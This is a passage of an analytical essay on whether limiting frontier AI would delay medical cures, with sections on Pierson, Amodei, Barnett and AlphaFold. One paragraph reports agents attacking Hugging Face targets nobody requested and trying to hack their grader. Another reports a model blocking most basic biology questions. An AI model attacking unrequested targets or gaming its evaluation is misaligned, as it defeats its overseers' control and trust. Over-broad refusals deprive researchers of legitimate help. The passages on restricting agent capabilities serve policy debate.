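Millidge notes in a footnote that people who cared only about their own survival should accept more AI risk as they get older, because their chance of dying rises. Emma Pierson, an AI professor at the University of California, Berkeley, has stronger personal reasons than most people her age to want faster medical progress. She carries a mutation that greatly raises her risk of breast, ovarian and other cancers. By 40, carriers have a one in four risk of breast cancer, twice an average woman's lifetime risk. In *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*, published in The Atlantic in June 2026, she writes that she is 35 and recently had her ovaries removed.

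Amodei mentored Pierson when she was a student. In 2024 he predicted that superhuman AI could compress a century of scientific progress into a decade and perhaps cut cancer mortality by 95 percent. Pierson nevertheless hopes for delays, and even hopes that GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, will disappoint.

She holds this view partly because she does not expect AI to cure cancer soon. In chess, a system can play against itself endlessly and record exactly what happens. Cancer researchers have limited data from experiments and trials, and they cannot experiment freely on patients. She says most of the AI experts in a survey she advised on also expect slower progress than the leaders of AI companies do.

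She also thinks scientists are not yet making full use of existing AI. Her examples are AlphaFold, systems that match or beat radiologists at many kinds of image analysis, and chatbots. Her doctoral students used to write code to analyse medical data, but now they describe their ideas in plain English and let AI do the rest. One recently came to her excited about a medical discovery made with AI's help.

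Pierson would welcome more powerful AI if its only effect were curing cancer. She objects that society is not ready for its other effects, and cites Anthropic's release of its Fable 5 model as an example. Anthropic feared that people might use the model to develop biological weapons, so it initially blocked answers to most basic biology questions. That made Fable 5 less useful for cancer research than weaker models. Days later, after the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, Anthropic shut the model down completely.

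A company that sells one general model to everyone may have to restrict its use in biology for all users, including cancer researchers. A company could offer a specialised system only to approved laboratories, although it could do the same with a general model.

AI Brief's *AI professor argues cancer promise does not justify rushing frontier AI* (2026) reports that Pierson would wait longer for medical gains from AI if a slower pace gave society more time to deal with effects on work, inequality, surveillance, warfare and people's sense of meaning. AI Brief calls her argument more nuanced because she has a personal stake in cancer research. That stake makes her sincerity hard to doubt but does not make her forecast about cancer more reliable.

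Her argument is open to several objections. If AI is unlikely to cure cancer soon, she gives up less by waiting than her title suggests. She can accept the extra risk for herself, but a slowdown would also impose it on patients who might choose differently. Thayer's claim about a computing bottleneck also conflicts with her view that medicine faces many barriers besides a lack of intelligence.

Her students rely on general-purpose models, so their experience is good evidence for her claim that existing AI is useful but poor evidence that specialised systems are enough. It also suggests that a pause a few years ago would have held back their research, because a laboratory limited to the models of that time could not have worked this way.

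### How much advocates expect to lose

Advocates of limits on AI disagree about how much those limits would hold back medicine. Moore claims that superintelligence is unnecessary, which implies that limits would hold it back little, if at all. Rodriguez comes close to this position when she says people are nowhere near making the most of the AI they already have.

Someone might also expect limits on general AI to prevent few cures because they expect little from it anyway. Slow Boring's *Can AI Cure Cancer?* reports that the journalist Kelsey Piper, who is broadly optimistic about AI, expects cancer cures to continue at roughly the rate of the past 40 years. She thinks language models do best at tasks with answers that people can verify, and many tasks in cancer biology lack such answers.

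Pierson is also confident in existing tools, which is hard to reconcile with this pessimism. Slow trials and scarce data hold back specialised systems as well as general ones. If these are the main obstacles, a pause would prevent few cures, but specialised systems would not deliver many either.

Other advocates accept that the losses could be large. In *AI #174*, Zvi quotes an OpenAI employee known as roon, who says that in many cases people would want AI to slow down "even at great cost to technological progress". Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, repeated the statement word for word.

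*How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (Javorsky, 2026) reports that cancer kills more than 600,000 Americans a year. If Amodei's 95 percent reduction were achievable, each year of delay in reaching it would mean about 570,000 additional American deaths at the current rate, which helps show what "great cost" might mean. Pierson can discount that number heavily because she doubts the prediction, but someone who believes Amodei needs a different reason to support a slowdown.

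In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes only for himself, acknowledges that restraint could delay the benefits of safe superintelligence for people alive today. He still favours restraint in principle, because humanity could be destroyed if developers need more time to make AI safe and do not get it. He particularly stresses the ability to slow down later if the evidence of danger grows. Building that ability would do little to slow medical progress until governments or companies used it.

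## The case that cures need general frontier models

Matthew Barnett thinks medicine cannot manage without better general AI systems, whereas advocates who would exempt specialised systems from limits assume it can. He has a commercial interest in general agents because he co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work across the economy. His post *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (Barnett, 2026) lists faster medical developments first among the benefits that he thinks justify speeding AI up. It appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as possible.

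### General agents and the economy around medicine

A commenter suggested that developers could advance biological tools such as AlphaFold while slowing down large language models. The commenter thought the biological tools had produced most of the scientific advances and the language models most of the problems. Barnett disagreed. He expects AlphaFold to do much less for human health than general-purpose digital agents that can replace human workers in many kinds of job.

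His reason is that medicine advances through a large infrastructure for discovering, developing, manufacturing and delivering new treatments. More spending on medical research in 1925 would not have given hospitals MRI scanners, he says, because the scanners needed industries that medical research alone would not have created, such as large-scale production of liquid helium. For similar reasons, he predicts that better medical AI alone would not reverse ageing, cure cancer or prevent Alzheimer's disease.

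The example supports his argument more strongly than he says. Physicists did not measure nuclear magnetic resonance, the effect MRI depends on, until 1938, and they were not trying to build a medical scanner. An AI that worked only on medicine would have had little reason to look for it.

But Barnett's agents are digital. They could design a helium plant and order its parts, but people or robots would have to build it and someone would have to pay for it. Treatments also differ in how much new industry they need. A company can make many new pills in existing factories, whereas a therapy grown from each patient's own cells needs special facilities and skilled staff for every batch.

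Barnett's example shows at most that better medical AI would not be enough on its own. The case for exempting specialised systems doesn't depend on medical AI being enough, because the rest of the economy would keep growing during a pause. The economy grew without AI in the half-century before the first MRI scanners. The real disagreement is about how much faster it would grow with general agents, and Barnett's reply gives no estimate of that.

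### AI as a virtual biologist

Amodei's case for general models is mainly about research. *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024) describes "powerful AI", a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It could do anything a person can through a computer, including ordering materials and directing experiments, and would work alone for weeks. Its developers could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. In October 2024, Amodei thought such a model could arrive as early as 2026.

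Amodei argues that AI could transform biology by acting as a "virtual biologist" that performs all the tasks biologists do. It would choose experiments and run them through laboratory robots, or tell people what to do, as a senior scientist tells graduate students. It would also invent new ways to measure living things. Many biologists doubt AI can transform their field, because it can analyse data but cannot produce more or better data. Amodei replies that they have the wrong kind of AI in mind. He praises AlphaFold as a proof of principle, "albeit with a narrow tool in a narrow domain".

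He estimates that powerful AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He thinks a small number of major discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. Many are broad techniques, such as CRISPR gene editing, that let scientists measure or change living things precisely. He thinks AI could make these discoveries at least ten times as often. At ten times the usual rate, 5 to 10 years would produce 50 to 100 years of progress.

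Amodei gives several reasons for expecting a tenfold increase. The same few researchers often make more than one of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many discoveries could have come earlier. Biologists, for example, had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Successful projects often began with little money and few supporters. Most of the discoveries probably do not depend on one another, so many copies of an AI could pursue them in parallel. He is very sceptical of getting 100 years of progress in one year, because scientists have to repeat experiments and each one takes time.

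Amodei calls all of this guesswork, and the result depends heavily on what happens in the rest of biology. Suppose major discoveries account for half of progress and come ten times as often, while everything else continues at its present pace. If the two halves simply add together, biology moves 5.5 times as fast, and 5 to 10 years yield roughly 28 to 55 years of progress. If each advance instead requires a major discovery and then ordinary work that currently takes just as long, speeding up only the discovery makes biology about 1.8 times as fast, and the same period yields 9 to 18 years of progress. Amodei gets the full 50 to 100 years because he thinks everything else in biology and medicine mostly follows from the major discoveries.

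CRISPR is also Amodei's best evidence that specialised systems would not be enough. A protein-structure predictor could not have found that part of a bacterium's immune system might edit human genes, because nobody had set that as a prediction task. Someone had to connect separate areas of biology, and Amodei thinks hundreds of similar discoveries are waiting to be made. However, a system could have this breadth within the life sciences without being able to write extremely good novels, an ability his definition of powerful AI includes. It would still need to read papers and plan experiments, so it would not qualify for the exception that Yudkowsky considered for biology.

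Amodei and Barnett disagree about what happens after a discovery. Amodei says that drugs are too cumbersome to develop, but that doctors and patients generally get to use a drug once it is developed. If he is right, a very good research agent could deliver most of the gain even if the rest of the economy changed little, provided trials did not hold it back. On Barnett's view, the agent's discoveries, like AlphaFold's, would be delayed by a lack of factories and staff.

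### Amodei's forecast after his call for pacing

Although Amodei has called for a slowdown, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. He said he felt the urgency personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei also survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago.

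Amodei's dates have hardly moved. In October 2024 he wrote that on an aggressive timeline the medical gains might come in 7 to 12 years, or 2031 to 2036. Five to ten years from September 2026 gives the same range. Reece (2026), in *Disease relics*, quotes a clip circulating in November in which Amodei says that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness will be relics in "less than a decade". He does not seem to have added any time for the slowdown he wants.

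This may be because the slowdown is modest. He says pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress, and he thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. A delay that short fits within a five-year range, though it would matter a great deal to patients who died during it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. His reasons include AI's benefits and the fear that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. The 5 to 10 years in his 2024 estimate begin only once powerful AI exists, so the estimate is compatible with those limits if developers can reach powerful AI without full self-improvement. If they cannot, his proposal would delay the cures he predicts.

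Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts AI's great potential more than he argues for it. That is a fair criticism of how the pacing essays open, but Amodei made the argument in his 2024 essay, where he warned that most of the details could turn out wrong.

### Vaccines, automated laboratories and hospital tools

In July 2026 a writer in Persuasion, an online magazine, answered an article there by Miotti calling for an international treaty to ban superintelligence. The writer accepts that people could use AI to design a deadly new virus, but argues that they could also use the same AI to quickly develop a vaccine against it, or even one vaccine against all such threats, and that a ban on developing these systems would prevent both.

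This is a good objection to a rule that bans every system capable of designing a virus, but a weaker one to a ban on superintelligence, because the writer gives no reason to think that designing a vaccine requires superintelligence. The system that designs the virus or the vaccine need not be general either. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute was worried about a specialised drug-generating model that could propose both medicines and weapons.

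Barnett's point about infrastructure also makes the vaccine less reassuring. A virus can spread without the trials, factories and clinics that a vaccine needs. The mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 were approved in nine months. Amodei considers that much faster than usual, though he thinks it arguably should have taken about two. Even two months is a long time in an outbreak of a highly contagious virus.

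In *AI teaches a bitter biology lesson*, Albergotti (2026), technology editor of the news site Semafor, thinks biologists are now learning what the computer scientist Richard Sutton called the "bitter lesson". Sutton argued in 2019 that AI advanced most when researchers stopped building in their own knowledge and relied on more computing power instead. Albergotti says a new generation of drugs, soon to reach the market, came from brute-force analysis of huge datasets rather than from elegant hypotheses. He expects AI agents to run experiments in automated laboratories, analyse the results and design the next round, while robots handle mice and slice tissue around the clock.

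If Albergotti is right, the custom models that Javorsky praises may lose their advantage, because scientists build them from carefully curated data. But a system can use enormous amounts of data and computation and still be specialised. Two of Sutton's own examples were chess and Go, where single-game programs that relied on large-scale search and learning beat those built around human expertise. In Albergotti's account, the general-purpose part is the chatbot or agent that plans the experiments, and he doesn't discuss how capable it has to be.

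Albergotti's account also conflicts with Amodei's. Amodei thinks major discoveries come from ingenuity, and he cites the fact that a few researchers make many of them as evidence against random search. Albergotti expects breakthroughs to come from trial and error on an industrial scale. If Albergotti is right, medicine needs robots, measurements and large biological datasets more than it needs millions of artificial geniuses, and a limit on frontier models would delay cures less.

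The September Townhall column quotes an emergency doctor who distinguishes hospital tools from the frontier models now causing alarm, but the writer concludes that nobody should slow AI down. The most relevant evidence for that broader conclusion is OpenAI's antibiotic case study and Anthropic's move into drug discovery. However, OpenAI sells the model it describes in the case study, and Anthropic's opening of laboratories shows what the company expects from AI, not what AI has achieved in drug discovery. How well general models perform in biology is a separate question that experiments can test.

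Most of the column's other evidence concerns hospitals. The writer cites an economics paper estimating that broader use of AI could save roughly $200 billion to $360 billion a year in healthcare. The writer also reports that a quarter of hospitalised Medicare patients suffered harm in one month, and that reviewers judged 43 percent of that harm preventable. These figures support Barnett's view that medicine depends on delivering care as well as discovering treatments. They are weaker evidence for building more powerful models, because hospitals could cut costs and prevent errors by making better use of the AI they already have.

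### Whether usefulness and danger can be separated

Barnett's most important claim is that general agents are dangerous for the same reason they are useful. He says people worry about these agents because the agents would do more than anything else to accelerate technology. He concludes that nobody can remove the danger without making the agents less useful.

Even if Barnett is right, an agent useful for biology need not be dangerous, because his argument concerns the agents that would be *most* useful for technology as a whole. Safer agents could be slightly less useful or almost worthless, and the number of lost cures depends on how much less useful they are. To show that medicine needs dangerous agents, Barnett would have to show that every agent good enough to find important cures is too dangerous to allow.

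Amodei's definition of powerful AI makes this easier to test, because he lists the abilities separately. A virtual biologist would use most of them, but developers could restrict each one and keep part of its value:

| Ability | Use in biology | Possible restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptional skill in most fields | Biology, chemistry, statistics and programming | No training in cyberattack or manipulation |
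| Full use of a computer and the internet | Reading papers, ordering materials | Approved databases and suppliers only |
| Weeks of independent work | Running a series of experiments | A scientist approves each new experiment |
| Control of robots and equipment | Carrying out experiments | Access to one supervised laboratory |
| Millions of fast copies | Pursuing many discoveries at once | Fewer copies, with limits on communication |

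Some of these restrictions would hardly slow medical research. If cells take a week to grow, having a scientist spend an hour checking the next experiment adds little delay. Limiting the number of copies would slow research more, because Amodei expects much of the acceleration to come from pursuing many discoveries in parallel. Removing skill at cyberattacks would be harder than it looks in the table, because a biologist's agent has to program well and a good programmer can learn to find security flaws.

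The attack on Hugging Face, which helped persuade Amodei to call for pacing, had little to do with biology. He writes that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded their performance. An agent that designs antibiotics needs much less network access, hacking skill and coordination among copies than those agents needed.

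Extra ability probably also stops helping sooner in biology than in hacking. Amodei limits his forecast to about a tenfold acceleration because experiments take time however clever the scientist is, whereas an attacker can test an idea in software almost immediately. Beyond some level of ability, making an agent more capable may therefore make it much more dangerous but only a little faster at finding cures.

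Beneficial and dangerous capabilities are hardest to separate in the case of biological weapons. Knowledge of how a virus enters human cells helps both vaccine designers and attackers. When Anthropic blocked most basic biology questions on Fable 5, the model became safer but less useful for cancer research, as Barnett would predict. But specialised biological models have the same overlap, so it is no reason to prefer general ones. A developer can also reduce misuse by restricting who gets access, which leaves the model's abilities intact for approved scientists.

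Amodei's second pacing essay offers another answer to Barnett. He agrees that AI can do great good and great harm because it captures the power of human thought. But he says the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. Two equally useful models could then carry very different risks. Zvi accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, apart from economic and social effects, but he considers Anthropic's standards badly inadequate for superintelligence. He thinks Barnett's claim is too strong for current models but may be right about much more powerful ones.

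The answer also depends on which case for general AI is correct. If cures depend mainly on research, as Amodei believes, an agent restricted to biology could still provide much of the benefit. If they depend on growth across the economy, as Barnett believes, the same restriction would remove the breadth that made the agent valuable. Barnett's claim that danger and usefulness are linked is therefore most convincing when combined with his claim about infrastructure.

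Even then, if nobody can have the most useful agents without the danger, speeding up the cures also speeds up the danger, so the link alone is not a reason to develop AI faster. Barnett still favours acceleration because he gives great weight to what AI could do for the billions of people alive today. Someone who accepts his whole argument about medicine but thinks a catastrophe is more likely than he does could still want to slow down.

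## What AlphaFold and the 2024 Nobel Prize show

Both sides of the dispute cite AlphaFold. Its value as evidence depends on what its developers needed to build it and how close its predictions have come to helping patients.

### How AlphaFold 2 works

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and their order is its sequence. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein can do. Reading a sequence is cheap, but finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. Researchers have tried to predict shape from sequence since the 1970s, according to Randolph's *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*.

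AlphaFold 2, the version behind the Nobel Prize, starts with the sequence of one protein. It searches databases for similar sequences from other organisms and lines them up, so that each column shows the same position in the chain across many species. The alignment contains clues about the protein's shape. Suppose positions 20 and 85 touch in the folded protein and carry opposite charges. A mutation that reverses the charge at position 20 may damage the protein unless another reverses the charge at position 85. Over millions of years the two positions tend to change together, so columns that change together often mark parts of the chain that are close in the folded protein.

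A neural network called the Evoformer then works on two tables. One holds the alignment, and the other holds what the network has inferred about every pair of positions in the protein. In each of 48 rounds, the network uses each table to update the other. It also compares pairs in groups of three positions. If A is 5 ångströms from B (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre) and B is 5 from C, then A and C can be at most 10 apart. DeepMind designed the calculation so that the network could learn to satisfy this constraint, called the triangle inequality, without having it programmed as a rule.

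Another part of the network turns the pair table into a structure. It treats each amino acid as a small rigid piece, starts with all the pieces at the same point, and moves and rotates them into place. AlphaFold then feeds the result back through the network three more times to refine it.

AlphaFold also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, which is a prediction of how well that part of the structure would match an experimental one. DeepMind treats scores above 90 as very high confidence and scores below 50 as very low. Very low scores often mark stretches of protein that have no fixed shape. A separate measure estimates the error in the relative position of two parts of a protein. Biologists need both, because AlphaFold can predict two halves of a protein correctly and still join them at the wrong angle.

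### The data and the 2020 contest

DeepMind trained AlphaFold on the Protein Data Bank, a free public archive where structural biologists have deposited their results since 1971. Moon (2026) reports in *Google shuts down its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold project* that the training used about 170,000 known structures. The archive's managers have used $100,000 as a rough cost of determining one structure again. At that price, replacing the training data would cost about $17 billion.

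DeepMind also produced some training data. It used an early version of the network to predict structures for about 350,000 sequences, kept the confident predictions and trained on those too. Hassabis mentioned AlphaFold's use of synthetic data when Semafor asked him about the shortage of real data for AI training. But the early network could make useful predictions only because it had already learned from experimental structures.

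AlphaFold's main training took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's AI chips, which is consistent with Aguirre's estimate that it used a tiny fraction of GPT-4's training compute.

DeepMind tested AlphaFold 2 in 2020 at CASP14, the fourteenth round of a contest in protein-structure prediction. The organisers give competitors the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have determined but not yet released, so nobody can look up the answers. The main score averages the percentages of amino acids placed within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4 out of 100, and the organisers consider about 90 comparable with experimental results.

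Fudan University's *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn't End It* describes AlphaFold 2 as five times better than its closest competitor. DeepMind's own paper in Nature reports a smaller lead, with a median backbone error of about 1 ångström against 2.8 for the next best method. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a systems biologist at Columbia University who attended the meeting, recalled being "in shock" at the result. John Moult, who co-founded the contest, called the problem "largely solved".

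In July 2021 DeepMind opened a free database of predicted protein structures. Researchers told Fortune (2021) that it could speed up the search for new drugs, potentially by years. DeepMind was already working with scientists looking for medicines for Chagas disease and leishmaniasis. A year later the database covered more than 200 million proteins, nearly all of those with catalogued sequences.

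Hassabis has compared this to "a billion years of PhD time done in one year", and he told the University of Cambridge that two million researchers were using AlphaFold. The billion-year figure seems to assume five years of a doctoral student's work for each of the 200 million structures. That overstates the gain, since nobody would have spent five years on most of those proteins. The predictions also vary in quality. When DeepMind and its partners first used AlphaFold to predict the structures of the human proteins, 58 percent of the amino acids had positions predicted with high confidence, and 36 percent with very high confidence.

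### What a structure leaves out

AlphaFold 2 mostly predicts the shapes of single proteins, although DeepMind later released a version for groups of proteins. Drug designers also need to know how a protein fits together with other molecules. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs announced in May 2024, predicts structures that combine proteins with DNA, RNA and small molecules, the class that includes most pills. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) explains that researchers could use AlphaFold 3 to map how a candidate medicine might attach to its target. Unlike AlphaFold 2, the model starts from a cloud of randomly placed atoms and removes the randomness step by step, as image generators do with pixels.

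DeepMind first offered AlphaFold 3 only through a website, for non-commercial research. It released the code to academics six months later. An exemption from a pause would not have given a small drug company access to the model.

Moult told Randolph that "a whole string" of related problems remains. Many proteins switch between shapes as they work, and researchers struggle to predict those changes or how molecules will bind to each shape. DeepMind also did not train AlphaFold 2 to predict whether a single mutation damages a protein, which patients with inherited diseases often need to know.

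A drug company can know a protein's exact structure without knowing whether the protein matters in a disease. Merck's verubecestat, an experimental drug for Alzheimer's disease, blocks an enzyme that helps to produce the protein fragments found in patients' brains. The drug reached the enzyme and reduced the fragments, but it did not slow the disease. In a trial of people with early symptoms, those taking it did slightly worse on some measures than those taking a placebo. Better structure prediction would not have prevented this failure, because scientists had known the enzyme's structure since 2000.

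Daphne Koller, founder of the AI drug developer Insitro, compares a drug to a key and its target to a lock. *Biology Is Outsmarting Investors Betting Billions on AI Drugs*, a Wall Street Journal column republished by the Hindustan Times, uses her comparison to argue that AI is getting better at making keys, but most drugs that fail in trials fit the wrong locks. Even a drug that fits the right lock may be unsafe, because it may also fit other locks in the body or the liver may turn it into something toxic.

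### Independent tests of AlphaFold's usefulness

Some of the best evidence on AlphaFold's accuracy comes from scientists who determine structures by experiment. In a 2023 paper in Nature Methods, Terwilliger and colleagues compared its predictions with raw data from X-ray experiments. They found that even its most confident predictions had errors about twice as large as those in good experimental structures. About a tenth of these predictions contained errors serious enough to make the affected parts unusable for detailed work such as drug design. They concluded that biologists should treat the predictions as valuable hypotheses, which speed up experiments but don't replace them.

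Two studies tested AlphaFold's predicted structures in early drug discovery using docking. Docking software fits a candidate molecule into a protein's structure and estimates how well it binds. Wong and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a study of antibiotics in Molecular Systems Biology in 2022. They docked 218 compounds that kill *E. coli* against AlphaFold structures of 296 essential *E. coli* proteins, and checked the results for 12 of the proteins in the laboratory. The software distinguished real binding from false matches no better than chance, and did about as badly with experimental structures. Scoring the matches with machine learning helped somewhat.

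Lyu and colleagues reported better results in Science in 2024. They used both AlphaFold and experimental structures of two human receptors to search huge libraries for molecules that would bind to them, then tested hundreds of the candidates. The AlphaFold structures led to working molecules about as often as the experimental ones did.

These results are more compatible than they look. In both studies, AlphaFold's structures were about as useful as experimental ones, so a missing structure was no longer the main obstacle for those proteins. The next obstacle for Wong and colleagues was predicting what binds to them.

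AlphaFold's overall effect on research is harder to measure. In a 2025 report supported by Google DeepMind, the Innovation Growth Lab, an innovation policy research group, found that scientists who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40 percent more new experimental structures. It also found that clinical articles were about twice as likely to cite research linked to AlphaFold 2. If those figures are right, the tool increased demand for laboratory work rather than replacing it. But the laboratories that adopted AlphaFold early may already have been more productive than others, and a citation in a clinical article does not show that the research led to a treatment.

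### What the Nobel Prize rewarded

David Baker of the University of Washington received half of the 2024 chemistry prize, as Gavi's *I was a beta tester for the Nobel prize-winning AlphaFold AI* notes. The Royal Swedish Academy honoured him "for computational protein design" and Hassabis and Jumper "for protein structure prediction", and its citation does not mention a drug or a disease.

Baker's half of the prize supports the case for specialised systems at least as well as AlphaFold's does. Protein design reverses structure prediction by starting with a desired shape and looking for a sequence that will fold into it. In 2003 his laboratory used Rosetta, a specialised program based on physics and statistics rather than a neural network, to design a protein unlike any known in nature. His institute later designed, without general-purpose AI, the protein particle in SKYCovione, a COVID-19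 vaccine that South Korea approved in 2022.

The chemistry prize is not evidence that specialised systems can produce most of the cures people hope for, because the Academy did not compare specialised AI with general AI. In the same week it gave the physics prize to John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton for work that underlies neural networks of every kind, including those in chatbots.

### AlphaFold as evidence for specialised systems

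AlphaFold 2 succeeded without a frontier language model, internet text or any ability to plan. Its training compute was below every threshold in the proposals compared earlier. It also doesn't choose its own goals, so the main fear behind those proposals, losing control of a highly capable autonomous system, hardly applies to it.

Further progress also did not depend on DeepMind. In July 2021, Baker's laboratory published RoseTTAFold, which approached AlphaFold 2's accuracy. AlQuraishi's group later rebuilt AlphaFold 2 from scratch and released the training code. It helped both groups to know that the problem could be solved and roughly how DeepMind had done it. But their success suggests that universities can keep improving a specialised system after a large company has developed it.

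Hassabis told the Guardian in the summer of 2025 that he would have preferred to keep AI in the laboratory longer and to have "done more things like AlphaFold". Briefly's *Demis Hassabis on our AI future* links the remark to his concern about how society is adapting to AI. Crouse (2025), in *AI Will Be '10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution'*, reports that in the same interview he expected the change to come perhaps ten times faster than the Industrial Revolution.

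Advocates of limits can fairly cite this as evidence that a leading developer would have preferred a slower public release and more scientific tools. But it does not support a ban on developing general AI, because researchers would keep working on the technology while it stayed in the lab.

In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, Hassabis (2024) says that he and his co-founders set up DeepMind in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most mental tasks. He told the University of Cambridge that he always believed AGI could be "the ultimate general purpose tool" for understanding the universe. In August 2026 he stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, as Semafor's *Google DeepMind boss steps down* (2026) reported. NDTV Profit's *Demis Hassabis To Step Down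 As Google DeepMind CEO* quotes memos in which Hassabis calls AGI "close at hand" and Alphabet's chief executive says the new role will let Hassabis give AGI his full attention.

### Why few medical problems resemble protein folding

In his Nobel lecture, Hassabis says a problem suited to this kind of AI should have an enormous number of possible answers, a clear measure of success, and either plenty of data or an accurate simulator. Protein folding met all of these conditions. Moult thinks DeepMind chose it partly because the company could show "in a clean way" whether it had succeeded.

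Other steps in finding a medicine meet the conditions less well:

| Task | Data to learn from | How researchers check an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a protein's shape | About 170,000 public structures | Compare it with an experimental structure |
| Predicting what binds to a protein | Fewer public examples, with much of the data inside drug companies | Measure binding in a laboratory |
| Choosing a target for a disease | Scattered evidence from genetics, cells and animals | Treat patients and wait, often for years |
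| Predicting safety in people | Trial results and side-effect reports, often unpublished | Human trials, then years of use |

Data and feedback get worse toward the bottom of the table, where the causes of drug failure tend to be. Specialised systems have therefore done best at a step that rarely decides whether a patient gets a cure. Researchers could collect better data for the later steps, as structural biologists did for proteins, but the protein data took half a century and a great deal of public money to collect.

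The same obstacles affect general-purpose models. A chatbot cannot learn which proteins drive a disease from experiments nobody has done. But a general model might help to plan those experiments or connect scattered evidence in the literature, which AlphaFold cannot do. AlphaFold's limits are therefore evidence that medicine needs more than structure prediction, but they don't establish that a frontier model would supply the rest.

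### What AlphaFold owes to the pursuit of general AI

AlphaFold came from DeepMind, a company trying to build general AI, and opponents of a slowdown can argue that it would have taken longer to arrive without that ambition. According to New Statesman (2020), DeepMind chose problems for what they could add to its research on neural networks, in pursuit of its mission to "solve intelligence". Google bought the company for £400 million in 2014 and covered its losses, which were about £477 million in 2019 alone.

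Some of AlphaFold's technical ideas also came from outside biology. AlphaFold 2 uses attention, a method for weighting parts of a network's input by their relevance to one another. Attention became the core of modern language models after Google researchers built a translation system around it in 2017. A rule like the broader research ban in the commentary to Scher and colleagues' draft treaty might prevent a similar advance in language modelling from ever reaching biologists. However, translation is itself a fairly specialised task, so this history also shows that narrow work can produce useful methods.

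Hassabis has described specialised systems as both a product of the search for general AI and a reason for it. In Scientific American's *One of the Biggest Problems in Biology Has Finally Been Solved*, he says DeepMind's mission was always to develop general-purpose algorithms, but also that "the end goal was to develop things like AlphaFold".

DeepMind gave a group of excellent machine-learning researchers several years in which they did not have to publish papers or earn revenue. The work probably did not require a general AI company's money, because the computation was cheap, the data were free, and a government that had helped pay for thousands of protein structures could have afforded the research team. A public laboratory could offer researchers the same conditions, though none did so in time to win at CASP14. DeepMind's ambition to build AGI also helped it recruit those researchers,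 and a public laboratory with a narrower mission might have found that harder.

Hassabis told Fortune that commercial success is vital for Google to keep offering resources such as AlphaFold to the public for free. If a limit on frontier AI reduced that income, someone else might have to pay for the AlphaFold database, even if the limit exempted AlphaFold itself. A research funder could do so, because the database would cost little compared with creating the Protein Data Bank.

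### Where the AlphaFold team went

By summer 2026 Google DeepMind had broken up the AlphaFold team. The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*, citing a Financial Times report, says that most of the original authors had moved to other projects and almost a quarter had left the company. Some of those who stayed with Google or its affiliates now work with Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. Others work on enzyme design, genomics or nuclear fusion, or have joined Isomorphic Labs. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's AI for science team, said its strategy of choosing a concrete grand challenge for each project had "evolved". DeepMind now also builds Gemini-based systems to assist scientists.

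Roy, Love and Metz report in *Nobel prize winner John Jumper to leave Google's DeepMind for Anthropic* that Jumper had become a key member of Google's effort to build AI coding tools before he announced in June that he was leaving. Mint's *Google DeepMind loses Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic* adds that he had not said what he would do at Anthropic, which also works on biology. He may return to science there, but he spent his last months at Google on software that competes with Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

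Opponents of a slowdown can cite this as evidence that the people who built the best-known specialised system now see more promise in general ones. Supporters can reply that no law forced the team off protein research, and that at least some of its members left it because of competition over general AI, which is the kind of loss Millidge and Javorsky blame on the race. A pause would have removed one reason for moving Jumper to coding, but it would not have guaranteed him another biology project.

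Moult was not surprised that DeepMind had moved on, because the team had achieved what it set out to do. That is the simplest explanation, and it accounts for much of what happened. A DeepMind spokesperson told Randolph that many of the moves took place more than a year before the news came out. The public database and prediction server remain available, although Moon's headline says that Google shut AlphaFold down.

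### Isomorphic Labs and the wait for patients

Isomorphic Labs is the most direct test of whether AlphaFold's success can lead to medicines. Alphabet launched the company from DeepMind in 2021, and Hassabis runs it alongside his other work. It has research agreements with Eli Lilly, Novartis and Johnson & Johnson, and its own programmes focus on cancer and immune diseases.

Isomorphic raised $600 million in March 2025, $2.1 billion in May 2026 and $5 billion that November. The total of $7.7 billion is more than the $7.2 billion that Javorsky gives as the yearly budget of the US National Cancer Institute. Jensen (2026), in *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise*, notes that the two 2026 rounds were the largest in biotechnology that year, and that the second came while investors were selling technology stocks. Specialised medical AI can evidently attract money when enthusiasm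 for the wider AI industry weakens. But Alphabet took part in all three rounds, so some of this funding depends on a company that builds frontier models.

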